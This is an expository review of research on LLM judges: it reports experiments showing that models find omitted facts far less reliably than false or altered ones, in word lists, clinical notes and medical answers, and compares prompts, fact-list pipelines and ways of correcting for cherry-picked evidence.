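In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues compared two tasks that use the same knowledge. The first is to judge whether a given item meets some requirement. The second is to list every item that meets the requirement and no others.

A judge asked whether a summary of this trial should mention liver injuries only has to decide whether one given fact belongs, and most judges would probably answer correctly. To write a critique that names everything the summary should have mentioned, the judge has to come up with the full list of facts itself.

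In their main test, Chen and colleagues gave models 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either listed all the words that fit the rule or answered yes or no about one word at a time. The answers are certain, and every candidate is in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall any words from memory. These are the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Listing the set | Judging one word at a time | Gap |
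|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging words than at listing them. But the Qwen models up to 14 billion parameters could write a short program expressing the rule, and when Chen and colleagues ran them, these programs picked the right words almost perfectly (F1 of at least 0.978). So the models got the rule right but had trouble applying it to a whole list in one go.

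Part of the difficulty was keeping to the list. Of the words that the smallest Qwen model named, 42% weren't among the 15 it had been given. The 14-billion-parameter model hardly ever made this mistake, but its gap was almost as large. Even when this larger model had to mark all 15 words true or false in a single reply, it scored 0.528, far below the 0.761 it reached when it judged one word at a time.

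Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-5.1, from 0.259 to 0.008, and nearly closed it for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that can write before it answers can apply the rule to each word in turn.

This works when a short rule defines the set, but it is less reliable when the model has to work out the requirements itself. Chen and colleagues also had models write program tests from a prose description, then checked how well the tests separated correct programs from faulty ones. The models were better at judging the programs directly than at writing the tests. Reasoning narrowed this gap from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus 4.8. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 0.309 without reasoning and 0.441 with it, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude that reasoning widened it.

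A judge of summaries may face either kind of task. "Mention every serious side effect in the report" is close to a rule that a judge could apply to the report sentence by sentence. "Include everything a patient would need to know" leaves the judge to work out what a patient would need. If the analogy holds, reasoning should help more with the first instruction, but Chen and colleagues didn't test summaries.

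### Reviewing a list with something missing

Chen and colleagues also tested models as reviewers. Each model received an answer key that was supposed to contain every word the dictionary database WordNet lists for a given meaning. Some keys were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two valid words removed. The reviewer had to list any words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Unneeded additions per complete key |
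|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught planted extras six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model caught more omissions, but it also suggested more than five unneeded words for every complete key. Some of those suggestions may be synonyms that WordNet lacks.

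Synonyms are also a matter of opinion, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the 15-word lists, where the reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see every candidate and check it against the rule. It caught 94% of planted extras and 64% of planted omissions, a much smaller gap than in the earlier test, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms gave detection scores of 0.30 for extras and 0.09 for omissions. The 95% confidence interval for omissions runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so Chen and colleagues can't distinguish its detection of omissions from a general tendency to add words.

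The subtraction is probably too harsh, though. Any addition to a correct key counts as a false alarm, while a detection requires the reviewer to name the missing word. On the synonym keys, the same calculation gives −0.27 for omissions, because GPT-5.1 recovered 57% of the missing words but added something to 84% of the complete keys. A reviewer that added words at random would almost never add the right synonym, so GPT-5.1 was clearly finding real omissions, even though it couldn't tell when nothing was missing.

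A judge that reports omissions in most complete texts has a serious weakness, because its complaints are weak evidence that any particular text is incomplete. The facts it names may still be worth checking.

### Why checking can't prove that nothing is missing

Even an ideal reviewer would face part of this problem. Suppose a reviewer can name any item and always be told correctly whether it belongs in the set. It can check everything on the proposed list, but it can't ask about every item left off, and it doesn't know how many items the set contains. Chen and colleagues observe (Observation 2) that this reviewer can expose every wrong inclusion but can't establish that the list is complete.

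Suppose there are six candidates, A to F, and the proposed list is A and B. The reviewer confirms that both belong and has three questions left for the other four candidates. It asks about C, D and E, and the answer is no each time.

The true set could still be {A, B}, in which case the list is complete, or {A, B, F}, in which case it is missing F. The reviewer would have received the same answers in both cases, so it can't tell which is true. Asking about a different three candidates wouldn't help, because one would always be left over. But if the list had wrongly included C, a single question about C would have exposed the error.

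In the migraine example, A and B could be the trial's size and the reduction in migraine days, and F could be the liver injuries. A judge might consider the clinics' addresses, the placebo's brand and the trial's dates, and rightly decide that the summary can omit them all. That still wouldn't show that the summary is complete.

A reviewer can still notice an omission. It might have checked F first, and GPT-5.1 did recover many of the missing words. Given that the set had three members, a reviewer could also tell that something was missing, but it couldn't identify the missing member while several candidates were still unchecked.

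The argument also depends on the limit on questions, since the reviewer could have settled the matter with a fourth. A judge with a short source can, in principle, consider every fact in it and decide whether each belongs in the summary. There is no complete list of facts outside the source, so a judge can never finish searching for them. At best, it can report that it found nothing missing among the facts it considered.

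The proof isn't specific to language models, so people face the same limit, but they may be better at searching for missing facts. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as other errors.

The difference between wrong and missing items matters most when a text goes through several rounds of criticism. Suppose a summary should contain 12 facts. It makes 10 claims, of which 8 are among those facts and 2 are false. A reviewer that only challenges what is written can get the false claims removed, which raises the share of correct claims from 80% to 100%, so anyone who then checks the summary claim by claim will find no errors. But it still contains only 8 of the 12 facts, and further rounds of the same review won't add the other four.

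Chen and colleagues found something similar in a system that wrote and reviewed answer keys for school questions. Over successive rounds of review, wrong inclusions became less common and omissions more common, perhaps because the reviewer also removed some valid answers. An automated grader attributed 316 failures to omissions in the answer key and 33 to wrong inclusions. This ratio is only a rough guide, because rerunning the grader on the same failed items produced the same verdict for only a quarter of them.

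An incomplete answer key does further damage when developers use it to reward a model during training, because the model gets no reward for a correct answer that the key leaves out. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to give numbers that met a stated condition, using answer keys written by another model. In a test on separate conditions, that model's keys contained about 93% of the valid numbers and almost no wrong ones. Training on these keys instead of complete ones lowered the small model's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

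## Which instructions get a judge to find missing facts?

A judge can check whether a text contains a particular fact, but it can't be sure that nothing is missing. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether judges would find more omissions by checking for particular facts. They studied clinical notes of the kind produced by AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A judge then reads the transcript and the note and flags any problems. Omissions matter here because a doctor who reads a note that doesn't mention an allergy has no reason to suspect one.

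### Notes with one planted error

The experiment needed notes with one known fault each, and notes written by clinicians were a poor starting point. Fox and colleagues audited 98 of them from two public collections of simulated consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

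They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, used the list to repair the note, and planted a single error in a copy. This gave 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and its flawed copy. The main results use 495 of the pairs, of which 293 have an omission and 202 have an added or altered statement.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because a trace remained or the edited note read unnaturally. The omissions they kept include 150 complete removals, 86 notes that retain a fragment of the fact, and 57 that still state the fact elsewhere.

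### Eight versions of the same judge

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by varying three choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or completeness as well. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note either once or eight times, combining the eight results. All the judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

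They measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin, with ties counting as half. For example, one judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave equal scores in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585, where 0.5 is chance. In real use there is no clean twin, so they also measured how often each judge flagged single notes with an omission (detection) and single clean notes (false alarms).

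| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
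| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges were good at spotting added or altered content but poor at spotting omissions. Only the two yes/no judges that checked completeness detected omissions much more often than they raised false alarms, but they also flagged almost a third of the clean notes.

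The comparison is slightly imperfect because all the added and altered notes came from an earlier version of the benchmark. But when Fox and colleagues used only the newly built omission pairs, the gap for the best judge grew from 0.305 to 0.329.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. When Fox and colleagues gave it the prompt that asks for a single score on both criteria, its discrimination was 0.961 for added or altered content and 0.683 for omissions. It detected 19.9% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms, which is good enough to be of some use. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so the improvement may come from the model, the small amount of reasoning, or both.

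Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each, so the study is not evidence that people are better than judges at finding omissions.

### Rewording the question

Adding completeness to the judge's instructions raised discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average. Switching from yes/no answers to scores raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. None of these changes made detection usable, because each mostly made the judge flag more notes or fewer notes overall, whether or not facts were missing.

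Asking about completeness made the judge stricter overall, which was especially clear on a separate set of clinical texts where the faulty ones contained wrong statements but no omissions. When the prompt also asked whether the text was complete, the judge flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the sound ones, up from 52.8%. Asking for a corrected program had a similar effect on GPT-4o's code reviews.

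Explicitly telling a judge to report omissions did help. The prompt for a judge that the researchers' company uses in production stated that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement brought no improvement, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Such an instruction is therefore worth including, although the judge's discrimination on omissions was still only 0.556.

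Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, an automatic optimiser that runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score well. On the 20 consultations used to choose among rewrites, the best new prompt for a whole-note judge detected 25.0% of omissions, compared with 2.1% for the plain prompt. On 47 consultations not used in the optimisation, with each judge now asked eight times, the new prompt detected 8.4% and the plain one 13.0%. The apparent gain came from choosing the best prompt on a small sample.

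### Room to reason before the score

The optimiser tested every prompt with reasoning switched off. Fox and colleagues later took several prompts, left the wording unchanged, and gave the judge a large reasoning budget. These are the results for discrimination on 131 omission pairs from the unseen consultations:

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (both criteria, one score) | 0.570 | 0.670 |
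| Hand-engineered, with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Written by the optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Plain, with a list of facts supplied | 0.634 | 0.699 |

The plain prompt gained 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15), and a medium budget gave an intermediate result of 0.641. The hand-engineered prompt gained almost nothing, and it isn't clear why. Reasoning also improved the judges' results on added and altered content, which widened the gap between the two kinds of error. Only 20 pairs tested added and altered content, so the size of this change is uncertain.

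The optimiser's prompt bears most directly on the order of critique and verdict. It instructs the judge to make "a mental inventory" of the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but it also requires a single-line reply with the score first and any omissions after it. Without a reasoning budget, the judge had to give its verdict first, with nowhere to write the inventory beforehand. With the budget, it could make the inventory in its reasoning, and discrimination rose by 0.12.

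The inventory instruction may not explain this result, though, because the plain prompt did equally well without it on the same budget. The judges also used hidden reasoning instead of writing a visible critique. The experiment suggests that writing before scoring can help a judge notice omissions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary critique of a few sentences would be enough.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

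To catch an omission in a critique, a judge has to think of the missing fact, notice that the text lacks it, and take this into account in the score. Fox and colleagues did the first step for the judge by adding a list of the transcript's important facts to the plain prompt. With reasoning off, discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. When they had the judge mark each fact on a similar list as present or absent, instead of giving the note a single score, discrimination reached 0.786.

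The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the total improvement (0.064 out of 0.216), and the separate verdicts for the rest. This division is approximate, because the result with the list comes from a single run, and the plain judge's results ranged from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs. But the judge clearly made poor use of the list when it had to give one score per note, since it used only four different scores for all 198 notes. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for judging one item at a time in their word-list experiments.

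Fox and colleagues call the full procedure enumerate-then-check. Here is how it would work on the migraine summary, with the trial report in place of the transcript:

1. A model reads the report without seeing the summary and lists the important facts, with a supporting quotation for each. The list might include the 600 participants, the reduction in migraine days, and the eleven cases of serious liver injury.
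2. Another model removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too minor to expect in a summary. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. The liver injuries would be critical.
3. The judge reads the summary with the numbered list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, so they can't affect how hard it looks.
4. A model looks again for each fact marked absent. If it claims to have found one, it must quote the words from the summary, and a program checks that the quotation is real.
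5. The program flags the summary if any critical fact is absent.

As with an evidence lock, the system finalizes a written record before the verdict. But this record lists what to look for, and the judge can still see the summary while looking. Hiding the summary from the model that writes the list also keeps the list from favoring facts the summary includes.

The repeated search in step 4 may not be worthwhile. It overturned 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts, but the pipeline was no better at distinguishing flawed notes from clean ones.

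The kind of list matters too. On the full set of pairs, a G-Eval-style judge, which scores several general qualities separately, had a discrimination of 0.568 on omissions. A judge that wrote a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript and answered each one reached 0.647. A simple method that listed about 62 facts and measured how many the note covered reached 0.817. Naming the facts to look for evidently helps a judge find omissions much more than splitting the verdict into criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

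### Why an average hides one missing fact

The method with 62 facts flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because it flagged any note that was missing a fact on its list, and no real note contains all 62. Flagging only the notes that cover less than a certain share of the facts also works badly.

Suppose a list has 38 facts. A note that leaves out two minor ones covers 36 of the 38, or 94.7%. Another note leaves out only a serious drug allergy and covers 37, or 97.4%. Any coverage threshold high enough to fail the note that omits the allergy also fails the harmless one.

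In the experiment, lists had about 38 facts after the audit. Coverage averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, a difference of less than one fact. The pipeline's average gave critical facts four times the weight of peripheral ones, but with a threshold that kept false alarms at 2.1%, it detected only 7.6% of the omissions. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent detected 20.6%, with the same false-alarm rate and the same individual verdicts.

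Fact lists for measuring omissions are older than this study. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, also extracted facts from a medical conversation and checked which ones a summary left out. They avoided the problem with averages by adding up penalties:

score = sum, over all omitted facts, of the larger of importance and uniqueness.

Importance is 1 for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for anything else. To measure uniqueness, a model lists possible diagnoses and groups the facts that point to the same underlying cause. A fact that is alone in its group gets 1, and a fact in a group of four gets 1/4. The only clue to a rare illness therefore gets 1 for uniqueness, even though it might get a low score on a general rating of importance.

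In one example, a summary about a tired and dizzy patient omits her low haemoglobin (weighted 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three lesser facts (0.1 each), including a trip to Vermont. The weights add up to 1.8, however many other facts the summary contains. A weakness of using a sum is that ten trivial omissions count as much as one critical one. When Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors review 330 facts, the doctors broadly agreed with the method's judgments.

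### Two methods with usable detection

Fox and colleagues ended up with two methods that detect omissions at a tolerable false-alarm rate. One is the five-step pipeline. The other is the optimiser's prompt with a large reasoning budget, which flags any note that scores below 10. These are the results on the full set:

| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
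| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Discrimination, added or altered content | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single prompt finds more omissions for less money. But its detection rate comes from a majority vote over three runs, while its price is for one run. Individual runs detected slightly more omissions than the vote, between 38.6% and 41.0%, with false alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

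The pipeline's advantage is that a doctor can check each flag in seconds, because the flag names a missing fact, gives its severity and quotes the transcript. The single prompt also asks for a list of omissions after the score, but Fox and colleagues treated its flag as just a number. Whether those lists name the right facts is an important open question about critiques.

The pipeline is poor at detecting added and altered content because including something false does not lower a note's coverage. A system that uses it therefore needs a separate judge for false statements.

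Fox and colleagues chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, then applied them to the full set. They had not used most of that set to choose the rules. Neither rule is easy to adjust. If the single prompt flags only notes that score below 9, its detection rate falls to 14.3%. If the pipeline also flags absent facts that are merely supporting, it detects 59.0% of omissions but flags 35.7% of clean notes.

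### How many of the flags would be right?

How far a doctor should trust a flag depends on how common omissions are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. We can assume that 20% of notes have an omission, which is plausible because Fox and colleagues, in their companion study of three commercial scribes, found a verified omission in 87 of 565 notes (15%) by a strict standard.

Out of 1,000 notes, 200 then have an omission and 800 don't. The single prompt flags 36.9% of the 200, or about 74, and 6.2% of the 800, or about 50. So 74 of its 124 flags are right, which is 60%. Here is the same calculation for the pipeline and for the yes/no judge that checked both criteria eight times:

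| Method | Notes with an omission flagged (of 200) | Sound notes flagged (of 800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 74 | 50 | 60% |
| Pipeline | 49 | 22 | 69% |

The yes/no judge finds the most omissions, but its flags are hardly better than chance. A doctor who followed them up would read 342 notes to find 85 with an omission, a rate of 25%, compared with 20% for notes picked at random.

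With any of these methods, the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. The single prompt misses 126 of the 200 notes with an omission, so about 14% of the notes it doesn't flag have one, compared with 20% of all notes.

These shares are also uncertain because the false-alarm rates come from only 112 clean notes. The single prompt flagged 7 of them and the pipeline flagged 3. The 95% confidence interval for the single prompt's false-alarm rate runs from 3.1% to 12.3%, so anywhere from 43% to 75% of its flags could be correct. The pipeline's lead in the last column could easily be due to chance.

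False alarms are a larger problem on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The single prompt detected 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but it also flagged 44.2% of those in which earlier checks had found nothing. The pipeline detected 51.7% and flagged 22.4%. If omissions affected 20% of notes, only about a third of the single prompt's flags and 37% of the pipeline's would be right.

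Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the earlier checks missed. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the experiment, where the researchers had repaired every note before planting an error. When they changed the single prompt's rule to flag only scores below 8, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. They chose that threshold using the same notes, so it may do worse on others. Anyone using this method would need to set the threshold on their own notes, including some that people have carefully checked.

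### Did the test favour the pipeline?

Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing the facts in a transcript and checking them against a note. The pipeline does the same and uses some of the same models, so it might do well because it resembles the process that produced the benchmark.

They reply that the simple method with 62 facts had a discrimination of 0.801 on the unseen consultations, within the pipeline's range, even though it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. The process for listing facts also recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. When the pipeline and the best of the eight judges gave different verdicts on ten notes, a physician who didn't know which verdict came from which agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

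These replies answer the concern about shared prompts and models well. They are less convincing about the shared approach, because the method with 62 facts also lists and checks facts. The physician was an author of the study, and ten selected disagreements are weak evidence of overall accuracy. The real notes are better evidence because nobody planted their errors. The pipeline flagged 45 notes with a verified omission and, by a rough comparison of wording, named the verified fact in 34 of them. But the same research group had verified those omissions, so an independent test would still be valuable.

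The researchers also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools at a company called Composo and designed the pipeline themselves. They disclose this and have released the benchmark, prompts and judgments, except for material that would reveal the commercial scribes' notes. The results don't especially favor their product either, because a single prompt detected more omissions than the pipeline at a fraction of the cost.

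### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from one place in the note but stated elsewhere in it. Of the 57 omissions of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged 4, which is about its false-alarm rate. More reasoning didn't help. Without these cases, the pipeline's detection rate would be about 31% and the single prompt's 44%.

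In 55 of the 61 cases in the whole benchmark, the remaining statement of the fact was under a different heading. A doctor who looks for an examination finding under "Examination" may not see that the only mention is in the plan. Fox and colleagues cite the different headings in reply to the argument that the judges are right because a note that states a fact once doesn't omit it.

That concern is reasonable, but it is about where the note puts a fact. In 37 of the 61 cases, the fact was still in the assessment or plan, where someone who reads the whole note would find it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this. The problem hardly arises for a short text such as the migraine summary.

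### When there is no source to list from

A judge can check a clinical note against a transcript, but many texts that people want to judge have no source document. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbots' answers to medical questions. Each judge saw only the question and the answer, and had to decide whether the answer left out something a patient needed to know.

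On two datasets, the judges' scores separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

Some of the prompts asked for something close to a critique of omissions. They told the judge to look for missing information and to follow four steps: identify the medical issue, list the standard considerations, list what the answer omits, and assess how serious each omission is. They also included examples that clinicians had graded. With one three-point scale, these prompts raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3-70B caught from 4% to 47%.

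But the judges mostly flagged more answers of both kinds. Across the twelve combinations of model, scale and dataset, the AUC rose by less than 0.02 on average. DeLucia and colleagues call the AUC flat, which is fair overall. However, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Llama in that case and fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for GPT-5 Mini.

The extra instructions led judges to mention more omissions in their critiques, but the judges often gave those omissions too little weight. Without the instructions, the explanation showed no awareness of the clinician's concern in 77.0% of the judges' misses on the three-point scale. With them, that figure fell to 49.9%, but the share of misses in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points.

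When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on her abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. Both additions seem sensible, but a system that revised the answer from the judge's critique would leave out the clinician's warning.

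Checklists didn't get models to find missing facts when the models had to write the checklists without a source. On one dataset, three models each wrote a checklist for every question and marked each item as met or not, and all three had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. On the other dataset, clinicians had written the checklists and the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, but that result is circular because the correct labels came from the same checklists.

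Outside medicine, DeLucia and colleagues cite BiGGen Bench, a benchmark on which judges agreed more closely with people when the judges had criteria written for the specific question instead of broad ones. The benchmark measures overall quality, so this result supports specific checklists but doesn't show that they help judges find omissions. For that, the checklist has to include the missing fact, which is much more likely when a model can take it from a source or an expert writes the list.

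### Learning which facts belong on the list

Even with a source, someone has to decide which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases that decision on what clinicians included in past summaries. The researchers had a model label 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 hospital admissions by whether each sentence's content appeared in the summary a clinician later wrote. They then trained a small model to predict these labels for new admissions. To find omissions in an AI-written summary, their system takes the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it and has a language model check whether the summary covers each one.

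They compared this with a system in which GPT-5 Mini rated the importance of every sentence. Both systems used the same model to check coverage, so they differed only in how they chose the facts. For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten omissions that each system ranked highest, without knowing which system had found them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained system and 3.3 from the GPT-5 Mini system. The trained system also cost about a sixth as much to run.

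This independently supports listing facts and then checking them, and shows that a better list helps the system find more real omissions. But Lin and colleagues didn't run the system on summaries known to be complete, so we don't know its false-alarm rate. Each clinician also rejected more than four of its ten suggestions on average.

A model trained on past summaries will also learn their gaps. If clinicians routinely leave out something important, the model will rank it low and won't report it as missing. A similar model trained on promotional summaries of drug trials could learn that liver injuries don't belong in a summary.

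## Can a critique expose true evidence that has been cherry-picked?

A careless writer may leave out facts that point in any direction, whereas a promotional writer mostly leaves out the ones that hurt the product. If cherry-picking seems likely, a judge can therefore lower its confidence in the conclusion even before it finds anything missing. To do that, it has to consider how the writer chose the evidence as well as whether the evidence is true. Economists have found that people often overlook how evidence was chosen, a mistake called selection neglect.

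### Averaging the numbers on the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid people to estimate the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side as their guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before they started. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any number not shown was below 100, and would be 70 on average.

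In one task, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Counting the two missing numbers as 70 each gives (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110. A control group that saw the same four numbers and two 70s had a median estimate of 110. Participants who had to infer the missing numbers had a median estimate of 120. That is halfway between 110 and 130, but among those who used a consistent method across tasks, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

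Two further experiments suggest that these people never thought about the missing numbers, rather than thinking about them and failing to do the sum. When the computer chose at random which numbers to show, so that there was no slant to correct, many people still averaged only what they could see. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce it.

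A prompt that tells a judge to consider what a text leaves out is a similar reminder. Every one of Enke's tasks had at least one missing number, so the reminder could never cause a false alarm, but a judge's prompt can. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a 2026 experiment in which a warning had this drawback. When four judges assessed texts alongside a record of whether documents were up to date, they missed problems that the texts revealed. After they were warned that the record might be wrong, three of them caught the problems again, but their false alarms also rose back to about the same level as with the texts alone.

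Readers can also learn from what a source withholds. Suppose companies can publish their safety results or withhold them, but can't lie. If readers assume that a silent company's results are average, every company with better results will publish them. The companies that stay silent are then worse than average, so readers lower their estimate of them, and more companies gain by publishing. In theory, this continues until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple game of this kind in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information.

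A skilled advocate may make the problem worse. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes, and the bias was more severe when the others were more sophisticated. Presumably sophisticated investors turn down bad projects, so the outcomes others see make the projects on offer look better than they are.

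### Three successes out of how many?

Suppose a treatment is equally likely to be good or poor. In each trial, a good treatment has an 80% chance of success and a poor one has a 40% chance. An advocate has run ten trials and reports three of them, all successes.

A naive reader assumes these three successes were the only trials. Each success is twice as likely with a good treatment as with a poor one, so the odds that the treatment is good are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or an 89% chance.

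But suppose this advocate reports three successes whenever there are three to report. With a good treatment, at least three of ten trials succeed more than 99.9% of the time. With a poor one, it happens 83% of the time. The odds are therefore only about 1.2 to 1 (1 ÷ 0.83), and the chance that the treatment is good is about 55%. The same three successes mean less the more trials the advocate had to choose from:

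| Trials run | Chance that a poor treatment gives at least three successes | Chance that the treatment is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 89% |
| 5 | 32% | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 55% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 50% |

Here is a critique that leaves the judge at 89%:

> The report describes all three trials accurately, and the treatment succeeded in each of them.

And here is one that brings it down to about 55%:

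> The advocate ran ten trials but reports only three, all successes. Even a poor treatment would usually succeed in at least three trials out of ten.

The effective critique gives the number of trials and compares the report with what a poor treatment would have produced, without naming any failed trial. A vaguer remark that other trials may exist would not let the judge choose between 89% and 50%.

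The correction also depends on the advocate's rule for choosing which results to report. If the advocate reports every success, three reported successes in ten trials mean that the other seven failed. A failure is three times as likely with a poor treatment as with a good one (60% against 20%), so the odds that the treatment is good become 8 to 2,187, a chance below 0.4%. A judge will rarely know which rule a writer followed, but it wouldn't need to if it had the results of all ten trials.

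### Taking a side with both sides in view

Xu tested this easier situation in *Cherry-pick Override*. The judges received 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims for which annotators gathered web evidence as questions and answers. For each claim, a judge could decide that the evidence supported it, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The dataset labels 150 of them as conflicting, a category that includes claims that mislead by selecting true facts.

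The judges received the evidence on both sides, so the experiment tests whether a judge disregards half of the evidence it has, not whether it can find what a writer has hidden. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted outright, with an average confidence of 96%.

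Xu then tested four newer judges one at a time, with their reasoning modes off or at a minimum. The full prompt strongly encouraged them to use the "conflicting" verdict. It described four situations that called for it, including cherry-picking, told judges not to collapse such cases into a refutation, and gave three examples. A neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and briefly explained each. In another version, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim in a separate call, then received its list along with the claim, the evidence and the full prompt. These are the percentages of conflicting claims on which each judge took a side:

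| Judge | Neutral prompt | Full prompt | Full prompt after listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.4 | 30.0 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.1 | 48.0 | 38.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.3 | 21.3 | 25.0 |

The wording of the prompt made more difference than listing the evidence. The GPT and Claude models did about as well when the prompt left out the examples and the four situations and kept only the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to collapse such cases. The two open models needed the full prompt.

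Xu reports in one passage that judges wrongly called more one-sided claims conflicting under the full prompt than under the neutral one, and in another passage reports the opposite. The first account is more plausible, since the full prompt tells judges to prefer that verdict. If it is right, the full prompt stopped GPT-5.6 Terra from taking a side on 51 conflicting claims but led it to call 9 more one-sided claims conflicting, which still seems worthwhile.

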